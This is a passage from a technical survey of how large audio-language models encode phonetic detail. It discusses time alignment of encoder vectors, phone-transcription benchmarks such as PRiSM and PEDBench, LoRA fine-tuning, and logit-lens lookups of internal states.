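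The bottom row of the table shows a problem with the scoring as much as with the model. The l takes up only 31% of the 340-millisecond vector's interval, yet a probe that detected the t, the vowel and the l in that vector would get credit only for the l. Testing which phones occur in the interval, and in what order, would be fairer, but that requires a different kind of probe from the usual one-label classifier.

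The blur at 40 milliseconds may do little harm. Rahul and colleagues found that phone probes scored almost the same with or without the less pure vectors. But they note that the two sets overlap heavily, and that a probe restricted to mixed vectors would be a stronger test.

### Information from other moments

A vector with a known interval can still hold information from outside it. This also happens in encoder-only models. Meng and colleagues found that HuBERT draws on about two seconds of audio on either side of a frame. In Whisper, the stretches of audio covered by neighbouring vectors overlap even before attention begins. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) calculates that the vectors are 20 milliseconds apart but each spans about 65 milliseconds of sound.

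Attention then spreads the information further. Cho and colleagues removed vectors from the largest Whisper model and measured its word error rate on clean read speech. The rate was 4.3% with nothing removed, 4.7% when they kept only every third vector of the encoder's output, and 16.2% when they kept only every third vector before the attention layers. Some of the damage in the last case may come from giving the attention layers a spacing they weren't trained on, so the small effect at the output is the better evidence. By that stage, a vector's neighbours hold much of what the decoder needs from it.

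Vectors that cover equal stretches of time can differ greatly in how much the transcript depends on them. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) trained a linear predictor of how much attention each audio position will receive inside the language model. Deleting the top tenth of positions in Voxtral raised the word error rate by 53 percentage points more than deleting the same number of equally loud positions.

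How far the mixing can reach depends on the encoder's design. Voxtral's encoder attends in both directions across each whole 30-second chunk. Qwen3-Omni's encoder was trained with attention windows of one to eight seconds. In the speech encoder used by the smaller Gemma 4 models, no frame can attend past the end of its own 480-millisecond chunk, according to *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go Without Changing Its Weights?* (2026).

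Inside the language model, each position can usually attend only to itself and earlier positions. A HuBERT state in the middle of the vowel of "tell" can include evidence from the following l, but a Gemma 4 12B state at the same moment can't. Any evidence the l provides about the vowel can appear only at later positions, so a phone may be best decoded from states slightly after it.

Training also does less than masked prediction to hold a state to its own moment, because LALMs mostly learn from the text they produce. Yang and colleagues write the objective for SALMONN-2 as

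$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n} \log p(y_n \mid y_{<n}, \mathcal{P})$$

where $y_n$ is the $n$-th piece of the answer and $\mathcal{P}$ is the whole input, audio included. The sum runs over pieces of text and contains no index for time. Any arrangement of the audio information that leads to the right text scores equally well.

In *Aligner-Encoders*, Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers to produce the first word piece from the first encoder vector, the second from the second, and so on, regardless of when the speaker said them. The encoders learned to move the information to the front of the sequence, largely within a single attention layer, and their error rates came close to those of standard recognisers. In such a model, a vector's position corresponds to a place in the transcript and gives almost no information about when the speaker said that word piece.

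LALM training allows this kind of relocation but doesn't require it, and some evidence suggests it stays limited. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues used clock time to match adapter outputs to words, then looked up the nearest entries in the language model's vocabulary. For up to half of the words, depending on the model and language, those entries were related to the word in meaning or sound. Such matches would be hard to explain if the adapters' inputs had been thoroughly shuffled. Inside the language model, backward-only attention also limits relocation, because information can move only to later positions.

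### Positions with no moment of their own

Text positions have no interval of audio. When an LALM answers "It is four o'clock", nothing in the recording corresponds to "four". Each word in a transcript does have a time in the recording, but no frame count links that time to the word's text position.

What connects a text position to the sound is attention. The weighted sum of vectors $v$ that a text position $q$ collects at each layer has an audio part and a text part:

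$$c_q = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audio}} a_{q,i}\,v_i \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}} a_{q,j}\,v_j$$

The attention weights $a$ add up to one, and each layer computes several sets of them in parallel. Park and colleagues found that at layer 2 of Qwen3-Omni, 16.2% of the attention from text positions went to audio. In the same model, images received 3.6%.

Attention weights change with depth, which makes it difficult to treat the audio position with the largest weight as the moment in the audio that a word came from. Park and colleagues ranked Qwen3-Omni's audio positions by the attention they received from the answer up to layer 2, and this ranking agreed only loosely with the ranking over all 48 layers (rank correlation 0.39).

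The attention weights also depend less on the question than one might expect. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, Park and colleagues compared the most-attended quarter of audio positions across different questions about the same passage. The overlap was 0.71, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets of that size score 0.14. They measured attention from the last few positions of the prompt, not from words of the answer, but the overlap suggests that much of the attention goes to positions useful for almost any question. Researchers who want word times from attention must choose layers and heads carefully.

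A few positions made from audio also don't correspond to a particular moment in the clip, so frame-by-frame labels don't make sense for them. DiVA, another LALM, uses learned queries whose outputs have no time order, so Park and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Mellow adds one vector that summarises the whole clip.

Some models also place text among the audio. Yang and colleagues argue that audio vectors preserve only relative order, so SALMONN-2 inserts written timestamps between them at regular intervals. Qwen3-Omni instead numbers its audio positions in steps of 80 milliseconds. According to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, tying position numbers to absolute time worked poorly for long videos, and Qwen3.5-Omni adds written timestamps, which appear at random intervals in audio. The timestamps help the model locate events, but because of them, the hundredth position after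 the start of the recording may not hold the hundredth audio vector.

### When the prompt comes first

A written prompt placed before the recording can change the states at audio positions, but not which moments they cover. Because a prompt placed after the recording has no effect on these states, Park and colleagues can decide which audio positions to discard before a question arrives.

If the prompt before a recording changes from "Transcribe this" to "Who is speaking?", the same vowel in that recording will have a different hidden state. Rahul and colleagues therefore ran Gemma 4 12B without a prompt. They also left out the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message in a conversational model.

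An, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Decode Never*, use the influence by placing a question such as "When did the second speaker start talking?" before the recording. The state at each 40-millisecond audio position in Qwen2.5-Omni can then encode whether the event is happening there, and they read the timing directly from those states. Because they fine-tuned the whole model for the task, their results show what audio positions can encode after such training, and those in an unmodified model may encode less.

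Information from a text prompt can leak into the results of a phone probe. If a prompt before the audio asks the model to check a transcript, a probe on the audio positions might do well because information about the words came from the text. Running the model without a prompt avoids this problem, as does putting all text after the audio. Researchers who want to study the model as people use it can keep the prompt first, but they should hold it constant and make sure it doesn't reveal the labels.

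### Permanent losses and bookkeeping

When different sounds produce the same vector, the difference between them is permanently lost. Averaging, codebooks, a single query covering a third of a second of audio, and a projection that drops part of its input can all cause this. The language model may still predict a missing sound from context, but a correct prediction isn't a record of what the speaker pronounced. This matters most for details that spelling ignores, such as the dark l in an American "tell".

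The time each vector covers does not reliably indicate how much phonetic information a model has lost. In the comparison by Ògúnrèmí and colleagues, phones were harder to identify after the adapter than before it in Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, but easier in Phi-4-Multimodal, even though each Phi-4-Multimodal vector covers twice as much time as a Qwen2-Audio vector.

Much of the remaining work is bookkeeping, in which a researcher has to discard the vectors that come from padding, subtract the number of text positions before the audio, and skip any timestamps inside it. A recording of $N$ samples should give Gemma 4 12B exactly $\lceil N/640 \rceil$ audio positions. Rahul and colleagues' program stops if the count is wrong, since one extra position would shift every label after it.

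Mixing leaves the information in the network, but possibly at a neighbouring position, where a probe with fixed labels can miss it. One quick check is to shift the labels by a position or two and see whether the probe's scores improve. Another is to measure how strongly each state responds to each moment of the input. Schmitt and colleagues used this approach to recover word times from an encoder that had reversed its sequence.

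By these criteria, Gemma 4 12B mostly requires keeping track of which vector covers which interval, since the intervals are known and the input projection is wide enough to keep every sample. The problem is more serious in SALMONN, where one vector has to represent three or four phones, and the 17 frames it is computed from exist only in the encoders, outside the language model that a researcher would want to inspect.

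## How much phonetic detail can be had by asking the model?

When a model's weights are closed, as Gemini's are, outside researchers can only send it a recording with a written request and study the reply. They might ask for a phonetic transcription, timestamps, or a judgement, such as where the speaker comes from. Prompting also takes far less work than extracting internal states, so researchers often use it on open models too.

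### How PRiSM compares models

In the PRiSM benchmark, Bharadwaj and colleagues compare seven specialised phone recognisers with two LALMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni. Six of the recognisers are encoders trained with CTC. The seventh, POWSM, has a decoder that outputs phones one at a time, much as an LALM outputs text.

In the first part of the benchmark, each system writes down the phones it finds in a recording. Three of the six collections of recordings contain English in many regional and foreign accents, and the other three contain languages that the recognisers were not trained on, including 45 small or endangered languages in the DoReCo corpus. Google doesn't publish Gemini's training data, so nobody can check whether those languages were also new to Gemini.

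The second part tests whether the phonetic information is good enough for practical tasks, such as detecting a speech disorder in a child or rating a learner's pronunciation. Bharadwaj and colleagues use three methods:

- A transcript probe is a small recurrent network trained on the phones a system wrote.
- A representation probe is trained on the system's last-layer hidden states, which it combines into one vector per recording.
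- In zero-shot prompting, the LALM gets the recording and the question, with no worked examples.

The benchmark runs the first two tests on the recognisers and the first and third on the LALMs, so it does not test the LALMs' hidden states.

The transcription prompt tells the LALM to act as an expert phonetician and, if a sound is unclear, to choose the "single most probable phoneme". Asking for the most probable phoneme encourages the model to fill gaps from its knowledge of the language, which makes it harder to tell how much of a transcription comes from the recording.

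### Counting errors in features

Some transcription errors are worse than others. Writing [d] for [t] gets only the voicing wrong, while writing [m] for [t] gets several things wrong at once. PRiSM therefore uses the phonetic feature error rate (PFER), which compares phones by articulatory features such as voicing and lip rounding:

$$\mathrm{PFER} = \frac{\sum_i D(u_i^*, u_i)}{\sum_i |u_i^*|}$$

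Here $u_i^*$ is the true phone sequence of recording $i$, $|u_i^*|$ is its length, and $u_i$ is the sequence the system produced. $D$ is an edit distance, the smallest total weight of the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.

Suppose each phone has 24 features, a wrong feature counts as 1/24 of an error, and an extra or missing phone counts as one error. The word "tell" has three phones, [tɛl]. If a system writes [dɛl], one feature is wrong, so PFER is 1/24 divided by 3, or 1.4%. A plain phone error rate would be 33%, because one phone in three is wrong. If the system leaves out the l, PFER is also 33%. If it repeats itself and writes [tɛltɛltɛltɛl], the nine extra phones bring PFER to 300%. PFER has no upper limit because a system can write any number of extra phones.

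Because PFER penalizes near misses only lightly, a system could ignore many of the details that interest a phonetician and still score well. For example, if a dark l differs from a plain one in two features, confusing them adds less than 3 percentage points to the PFER for "tell".

### What the transcriptions show

The table gives PFER for both LALMs and three of the recognisers. VoxAngeles covers 95 languages, and Tusom is a single language with little recorded data.

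| System | English, average | DoReCo | VoxAngeles | Tusom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIPA-CTC-NS | 10.6 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 23.1 |
| W2V2P-XLSR53 | 10.8 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 31.9 |
| POWSM | 17.5 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.0 | 150.2 | 49.0 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.7 | 105.3 | 19.7 | 36.3 |

On English, five of the six CTC encoders averaged between 10.6 and 11.2, so Qwen3-Omni was only slightly behind. The sixth, which had not been trained to transcribe phones from English recordings, averaged 15.2. On the unfamiliar languages, the seven recognisers averaged about 19 to 22, while Gemini averaged 53.8 and Qwen3-Omni 105.4.

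A few runaway outputs account for much of that gap. On DoReCo, 86% of Gemini's transcriptions had a PFER below 50 and only 1% exceeded 100. If the recordings were equally long, that 1% would need to average several thousand to bring the overall figure to 105.3, so the output would be dozens of times longer than the speech. For Qwen3-Omni, 91% were below 50 and 6% exceeded 100. The models failed to stop writing in these extreme cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they represent unfamiliar sounds.

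The typical transcription may still be worse than a recogniser's, since "below 50" includes scores as high as 49 and the recognisers averaged 17 to 18 on DoReCo. A median would show the usual quality better. Gemini came within three points of several recognisers on VoxAngeles, which suggests that its ordinary errors are much smaller than the averages imply.

### Two ways of asking the same model

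To summarise the practical tasks, Bharadwaj and colleagues average six of them, giving a task with $N_i$ test recordings and score $s_i$ a weight of $\ln N_i$:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i \ln(N_i)\, s_i}{\sum_i \ln(N_i)}$$

The probe on Whisper's encoder states scored 68.5, the highest in the benchmark, while both LALMs scored 41.5 when prompted. But the probe was trained on at least 1,800 labelled recordings for each task, and the LALMs were given no examples.

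The transcript probe is a fairer comparison, because every system had to write phones and the same kind of network then learned from them. The recognisers scored 39.6 to 44.3, Qwen3-Omni 39.2 and Gemini 31.6. Writing speech as phones loses a lot of information, even with a model built to do it. ZIPA-CTC, one of the recognisers, scored 62.9 when the probe used its states and 43.5 when it used its transcripts. The states also carry voice quality and rhythm, which phone symbols mostly omit and which help with several of the tasks.

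The individual tasks show how much the result depends on the method. In the table, "asked" means the LALM answered the question directly, and "transcript" means a probe answered it from the phones the same LALM wrote.

| Task | Gemini, asked | Gemini, transcript | Qwen3-Omni, asked | Qwen3-Omni, transcript | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent group in conversation | 32.7 | 6.4 | 18.2 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
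| Learner's pronunciation score | 35.8 | 20.1 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 1.5 |
| Speech disorder in a child | 75.3 | 95.0 | 70.9 | 98.9 | 41.8 |
| Home region of a Hindi speaker | 6.5 | 33.2 | 5.3 | 34.7 | 3.3 |

For the last task, the models had to give a latitude and longitude. Qwen3-Omni answered New Delhi for nearly every recording, and about 65% of Gemini's answers fell in three or four clusters near the city. Bharadwaj and colleagues discuss these results under the heading "LALMs lack phonetic perception".

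That conclusion is hard to accept in full, because a probe could find the right location about a third of the time from the phones these two models wrote. So the transcripts contained information about the speaker's region, though some of it may have been local vocabulary rather than pronunciation. The probe had also learned from 19,780 labelled recordings how speech varies from place to place, whereas an LALM would have to know this already. Part of the failure is therefore in turning the evidence into coordinates.

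The pattern is reversed for accents. Gemini's direct answers beat even the probe on Whisper's states, which scored 24.3, while Gemini's transcripts were almost useless. Gemini may have used intonation or word choice, which a string of phones doesn't preserve well. The near-perfect scores for speech disorders call for some caution because a transcript probe can exploit accidental cues such as output length, as Bharadwaj and colleagues warn.

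The scores also depend on the prompt. With one example per class in the prompt, Gemini's score for rating the severity of a speech disorder in Italian speakers rose from 21.4 to 42.0, but its score for identifying a non-native speaker's first language fell from 43.9 to 35.8. Qwen3-Omni's score for language identification dropped from 59.1 to 14.4. Letting Gemini reason before answering lowered its accent score from 32.7 to 24.9. When Gemini wrongly chose the Romance-language group, it mentioned Spanish, Italian or Portuguese in its reasoning 87% of the time.

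A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model's states lack the information. In *VocalGrad* (2026), probes could read changes in volume and background noise from the models' states, but the models failed to use this information in their answers. A right answer is better evidence that the information is present, provided the model could not have guessed it. If an LALM correctly writes a dark l where the speaker's accent would not predict one, some state must have carried that detail, though the answer doesn't show which layer or position it was in.

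Qwen3-Omni's weights are open, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could have examined its states directly. The representation probe in PRiSM reduces a whole recording to one vector, so it can work even if individual states align weakly with moments in the audio. Someone would have to choose a layer and pick out the audio positions, but could then train the same probe that gave Whisper 68.5. Without this test, PRiSM doesn't show whether Qwen3-Omni's states hold less phonetic information than Whisper's.

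### Sound or expectation

A system can produce a plausible phonetic transcription by recognising the words and writing their usual pronunciations. On the Speech Accent Archive, where every speaker reads the same English passage, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a program that converts spelling to phones without using the recordings, and its PFER was 10.2. With the audio, Gemini scored 13.2, Qwen3-Omni 9.1 and the best recogniser 8.9. A score near 10 on this test therefore doesn't prove that a system has detected anything about the individual speaker.

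PRiSM's masking test separates the two sources of information. Bharadwaj and colleagues replaced a share of the phones in TIMIT recordings with silence and removed the same phones from the reference. If they silence the l in "tell", for example, the reference becomes [tɛ]. A system that relies only on the sound should write [tɛ], but one that relies on familiar sound patterns may write [tɛl] and get an error for the extra phone. As the share of silenced phones grows, the first system's PFER should stay flat and the second's should rise.

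All the recognisers started at a similar PFER, but POWSM and the two ZIPA models did worse than the others when many phones were missing. POWSM's decoder bases each phone on those it has already written, so it can continue a familiar sequence through a gap. The ZIPA models have no such decoder, but they are trained to give similar outputs when the input is disturbed, which may teach them to fill gaps too. Neighbouring sounds also carry traces of a missing one (the vowel in "tell" shows some effect of the l), so a rising PFER isn't purely a sign of guessing.

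Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this test only on the specialised recognisers. Like POWSM, an LALM uses what it has already written to produce each new piece of text, so it might behave similarly, but that is a guess. The test needs only altered recordings and written output, so researchers could also run it on a closed model.

In *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for the same problem. They used a speech synthesiser to produce English words with one wrong or missing phone, then placed the same word and error in a sentence and in a longer passage. Each model had to transcribe the phones. The table gives the percentage of errors for which the model wrote what the synthesiser had actually pronounced.

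| Model | Word alone | In a sentence | In a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIPA-CTC | 79 | 82 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 66 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 72 | 58 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72 | 24 | 16 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 79 | 49 | 26 |

Gemini transcribed most of the pronunciation errors correctly in single words but missed most of them in context. Its error rate on the correctly pronounced phones of those words fell from 8.4% in single words to 3.0% in context. Both changes are consistent with a model that writes the expected pronunciation once the surrounding words make it clear. In passages, Audio Flamingo 3, an open-weight LALM, got even the correctly pronounced phones wrong 94% of the time, so its transcription had broken down. Qwen2.5-Omni's performance stayed steady, so LALMs don't necessarily lose these details in longer recordings.

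A model can have a low PFER and still show this tendency. On L2-ARCTIC, a collection of sentences read by non-native speakers, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest PFER of the 13 models, 9.6, narrowly ahead of ZIPA-CTC-NS at 10.0. In PRiSM, Gemini 2.5 Flash had trailed ZIPA-CTC-NS by three points on the same recordings. But when a speaker mispronounced a phone, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the expected phone 72% of the time. ZIPA-CTC-NS did so 74% of the time, so the problem is not confined to LALMs.

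Uncertain labels account for some of these misses. Shi and colleagues asked trained annotators to transcribe 100 of the recordings again, and the annotators' F1 for mispronunciations, measured against the original labels, was only 42. The best model scored 34. The labels are clearer for single words that trained speakers mispronounced deliberately, and GPT-Audio-1.5 scored 76 on those, level with the best specialised systems.

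Arabic gives a useful check because its spelling leaves out much of the pronunciation. The letter qaf can stand for a [k] in rural Palestinian speech and a glottal stop in the cities. In *SHAMS*, Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to transcribe Levantine Arabic phonetically from the audio, and it got 20.5% of characters wrong. When it first wrote an ordinary transcript and then converted that text to phones without the audio, the error rate was 18.9%. GPT-Audio's error rate was also higher when it transcribed phonetically from the audio (24.9%) than when Gemini converted its ordinary transcript to phones (23.3%).

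If the models had made good use of the pronunciation in the recordings, the direct method should have performed best. However, the differences are small, and part of the direct method's error comes from format, because the models sometimes replied in Arabic script, which Sapirstein and colleagues counted as entirely wrong. The written reasoning of another model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, also suggests that it makes limited use of pronunciation. According to *Phun-Bench* (2026), when the model had to compare the sounds of Chinese words, it often transcribed the audio first and then compared the romanised spellings.

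Text is a poor basis for answering phonetic questions. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that text-only language models score 10 to 15 percentage points lower on phonetics than on other kinds of knowledge about sound. Many failed to identify "cat" and "hat" as rhyming. An LALM that turns speech into words before comparing sounds may have the same weakness.

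Better word recognition can make mispronunciations harder to find. In *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model check for errors by comparing a speech recogniser's transcript with the sentence the learner was supposed to read. The system found 12.1% of the mispronounced words with a small version of Whisper, but only 8.4% with a large version. The researchers suggest that stronger recognisers correct the learner's errors while transcribing.

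### Training a model to write phones

A prompted LALM may do badly only because it was trained little on writing phonetic symbols. Researchers can test this with a small amount of extra training, often using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them.

Shi and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention layers of the language model in Qwen2.5-Omni, training about 10 million new weights on 3,696 TIMIT recordings. They left the audio encoder and everything else unchanged. On the deliberately mispronounced words, PFER fell from 8.8 to 3.4, and F1 for finding and correctly identifying the errors rose from 50 to 78. With the same training, Audio Flamingo 3's PFER fell from 20.6 to 4.4.

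The training did not change the parts that produce the vectors entering the language model, so it could not have added phonetic detail to them. Much of the detail missing from the original answers must therefore have already been in those vectors. This is good evidence about what reaches the language model, but weaker evidence about its hidden states, because the training changed the layers that compute them.

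Adding 396 synthetic words to the training data lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's PFER to 0.9 and raised its F1 to 90. The synthetic set had the same target words and errors as the test, so these scores mostly show that the model can transfer familiar examples from synthetic to human speech. The result after training on TIMIT alone is more informative.

Ahn and Nam (2025), in *English Pronunciation Evaluation without Complex Joint Training*, found a similar change in Phi-4-Multimodal. They trained it on 2,500 recordings of Mandarin speakers reading English, and its phoneme error rate fell from 79% to 11%. When they also trained the encoder and adapter, the best result was 14%, so changing the audio side brought no benefit here. Before any of this training, the model's *word* error rate was 97%. That is implausibly high for a model that Ahn and Nam describe as already good at speech recognition, so much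 of the initial failure was probably due to not producing the requested output format.

Scoring individual phones seems harder than transcribing them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, trained Qwen2-Audio on the same collection of learner speech to rate sentences, words and phonemes. Its ratings of sentence fluency correlated at 0.74 with those of human experts, about the same as an older specialised system's 0.75. For phonemes the correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for two specialised systems.

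Wang and colleagues interpret this as a limitation of such models on very fine-grained tasks. But the answer format may be partly responsible, because the model had to write all its ratings in one long answer. Its word ratings improved from 0.51 to 0.62 when it was trained to produce only those, and Wang and colleagues did not try training it to produce only phoneme ratings. Qwen2-Audio's adapter, which makes phones harder to identify, may also contribute.

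Training can raise a model's score without making it better at telling sounds apart. Liu and colleagues trained an LALM to point out mispronounced words and reached an F1 of 62.8, compared with 46.3 for GPT-4o-Audio, which they only prompted. The trained model scored higher because it flagged many more words. It found 88% of the mispronounced words, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-Audio, but a slightly smaller share of its flags were correct (49% compared with 53%).

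A model can also be trained to output phonemes as part of ordinary transcription. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a recogniser that writes the phonemes of an utterance before its words. Its transcripts were closer in sound to the reference and contained fewer invented passages. When a word looks wrong, a user can compare the phonemes with the recording, although a model trained on dictionary pronunciations may still write the standard form instead of what the speaker said.

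## What appears when internal states are matched to the model's vocabulary?

Fine-tuning can show that phonetic detail reaches the language model, but it also changes the model. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and compares its internal vectors with the vectors it stores for each word piece in its vocabulary, whose meanings researchers already know. If the vector at an audio position is close to the one for "tell", that position may represent the word. This comparison requires no training or phone labels.

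### Two ways to look up a vector

A language model has two tables of word-piece vectors, the embedding table at its input and the output layer at the other end.

With the embedding table, a researcher can find the entry nearest to an adapter's output. If $q$ is the adapter's vector, $E_i$ is the embedding of word piece $i$, and $m$ is the average of all the embeddings, the nearest entry is

$$\alpha = \arg\max_i \cos(q - m,\ E_i - m)$$

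The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Subtracting $m$ matters because embeddings tend to share a large common part, which makes them look alike. Suppose $m$ is (10, 0), $q$ is (10.5, 0.5), and two entries are (11, 1) and (10, −2). The plain cosines between $q$ and the entries are 0.999 and 0.970, which are almost the same. Subtracting $m$ from all three vectors changes the cosines to 1 and −0.71.

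The logit lens uses the output layer instead. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It applies the output layer early, to the hidden state $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_p^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_p^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $W_U$ has one row per word piece, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This can work because a middle-layer state is an unfinished version of the final one. The main limitation, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), is that the lens assumes middle-layer states share a vector space with the output vocabulary.

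Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentLens* that both methods resemble linear probes whose weights come from the model instead of from labelled data. Each row of the weight matrix stands for a word piece, rather than a phone as in the Gemma 4 phone probe, so the result is always a piece of text.

No vocabulary has an entry for the dark l as a sound. A vocabulary may contain the phonetic symbol ɫ, but the vector for that symbol reflects how people use it in writing. An American and a Scottish "tell" would ideally both match the entry "tell", which hides the difference in pronunciation. A sound can show up only indirectly, through word pieces whose spelling suggests it. Both methods also return a word for any input, including a cough or silence.

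### French speech, English neighbours

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues looked up the nearest entries for the adapter outputs of SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. They used 1,000 transcribed recordings in each of twelve languages, including French, Yorùbá, Tamil and Korean. Forced alignment told them which adapter vectors belonged to each spoken word, and so which vocabulary entries did. They then ran four tests on each word, stopping at the first one it passed:

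1. The word counts as transcribed if one of its entries is the word itself.
2. It counts as translated if an entry matches its translation.
3. It counts as related in meaning if an entry is close enough to it in a separate, multilingual set of word vectors (a cosine of about 0.54).
4. It counts as transliterated if the entries, pronounced one after another, contain at least half of its phones in the right order.

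One example is the French sentence *il est mort à Osaka mardi*, "he died in Osaka on Tuesday". The vocabulary entries matched to *mort* included its translation, "died". *Il* matched "him" and *mardi* matched "Sunday", and both counted as related in meaning. The other three words passed none of the tests, and the nearest entry for *Osaka* was "cal".

Half of the words, as here, is about the most that passed for any model and language.

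In SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal, more than 90% of the nearest vocabulary entries were English, whatever language the speaker used. Qwen2-Audio also had many Chinese entries. The models differed more in how the entries related to the spoken words. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which both use a Whisper encoder, the entries tended to be English words with the same meaning, even for languages outside the models' own instruction training. In Phi-4-Multimodal, they tended to be English words or word pieces that sounded similar. For French *mari* ("husband"), its entries were "mixtures", "aris" and "ari".

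Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training explains this. Whisper learned to translate speech into English as well as to transcribe it, while Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder learned only to transcribe. Comparing three models can't confirm this explanation, because they also differ in their language models, adapters and training data.

The tests check for a match in meaning before a match in sound. If the nearest entry to French *famille* were "family", the word would count as translated, although the two also sound alike. The counts could therefore understate the share of words represented by their sound.

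The lookup also misses much of what the vectors hold. When asked to transcribe French, Qwen2-Audio answered in French 97% of the time, with a word error rate of 20%. It could hardly have done this if its adapter's output contained only rough English meanings. SALMONN's results fit the English interpretation better. Only 12% of its transcripts of French were in French, and the models sometimes translated instead, for example giving "no longer works" for *ne marche plus*.

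### How often chance would spell a word

The test for sound is easy to pass. For French *vivez* ("live"), Qwen2-Audio's nine nearest vocabulary entries were "v", "Ave", "v", "ue", "es" and four Chinese or Japanese words. The word counted as transliterated because two of its four phones appeared in the right order.

A rough calculation shows how often this could happen by accident. Suppose nine unrelated entries contain 15 phones between them, and each phone is equally likely to be any of 30. A word with four different phones would then pass about 36% of the time, compared with about 2% for a single entry of three phones. Real languages use some phones much more than others, which would probably raise both figures.

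The number of entries per word depends on how much time each vector covers. A word lasting 360 milliseconds gets about nine entries in Qwen2-Audio, four or five in Phi-4-Multimodal, and one or two in SALMONN. Qwen2-Audio therefore has the most chances to pass each of the four tests. Phi-4-Multimodal has only about half as many, which makes its lean towards sound more convincing. Running the same tests on entries taken from a different word would give each model's rate of accidental matches.

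### What the adapter does to phones

Because the lookup can miss information, Ògúnrèmí and colleagues also trained linear probes on the vectors before and after each adapter, averaging the vectors over each phone or word. To test for meaning, they averaged the vectors over whole sentences and checked whether sentences that people judged similar had similar vectors.

| Model | Phone accuracy, encoder → adapter | Word accuracy, encoder → adapter | Correlation with judged meaning |
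|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 84.3 → 74.2 | 78.3 → 69.7 | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| SALMONN | 84.3 → 69.7 | 52.9 → 38.8 | 0.47 → 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.8 → 32.4 | 12.3 → 32.3 | 0.21 → 0.54 |

In Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, each adapter vector covers more time than an encoder vector, which by itself lowers phone accuracy. The lower accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the adapters discard phonetic detail in exchange for meaning.

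This is clearest in SALMONN, where each vector covers three or four phones. Typically, one of those phones runs into the next window, so its average includes two vectors, while the other two or three all get the same vector. A classifier has to give identical inputs the same label, so it can be right about only one of them unless a phone repeats. That would limit accuracy to between 50% and 67%. The reported 69.7% is slightly higher, so some detail of the procedure, perhaps the treatment of pauses, must have differed from this simplified description. Even so, the long windows could account for the whole drop.

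For Qwen2-Audio, the interval each vector covers only grows from 20 to 40 milliseconds. Vectors for short phones then include more of the neighbouring sounds, but it is less clear that this explains a drop of ten percentage points. A fairer comparison would first average the encoder's vectors over the same 40-millisecond intervals.

Phi-4-Multimodal's phone accuracy started very low and barely changed. Its word accuracy more than doubled. An adapter can't add information about a recording that its input lacks, so this one must have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read. A drop in probe accuracy could likewise mean that an adapter has made information harder to read without removing it. Probes on the language model's own layers can test whether phones are still readable there.

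### Reading the position where the answer begins

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to a text position. They gave three LALMs (DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct) a recording and a prompt ending in words such as "The speaker's gender is". They read the state at "is", where the next word should be the answer. Other prompts covered the language, the speaker's emotion, and the animal making the sound. Each attribute had 500 recordings.

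Their layer-wise information score is the share of recordings for which the lens ranks the correct answer above the other possible answers:

$$I^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,y_n = \arg\max_{y \in Y}\ p_n^{\ell}(y)\Big]$$

$Y$ is the list of possible answers, $y_n$ is the correct one for recording $n$, and $p_n^{\ell}(y)$ is the probability the lens assigns to answer $y$ at layer $\ell$. Restricting the comparison to $Y$ removes much of the noise in a lookup across the whole vocabulary. With nine animals to choose from, "dog" only needs a higher probability than eight other words, and random guessing would score 11%.

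The scores generally rose with depth, though with sudden drops and recoveries. For recordings that the model got wrong, the score tended to peak at some layer and then fall sharply. Part of that fall is built into the method, because the lens gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer, so these recordings must score zero there. The earlier peak is more informative because it suggests that the right answer was sometimes ahead before later layers pushed it down.

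Yang and colleagues also asked where the state at "is" gets its information. The word before it, such as "gender", usually had lower scores in the last few layers. When they blocked attention from "is" to the audio positions, and to the transcript that DeSTA2 also receives, scores and accuracy dropped notably in most cases. The models therefore take information directly from the audio just before answering, instead of relying on a summary stored at earlier words.

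This makes the audio positions a promising place to look for evidence about the sound. But the scoring method is hard to apply to phones, because it requires a word for every possible answer.

### Reading the audio positions themselves

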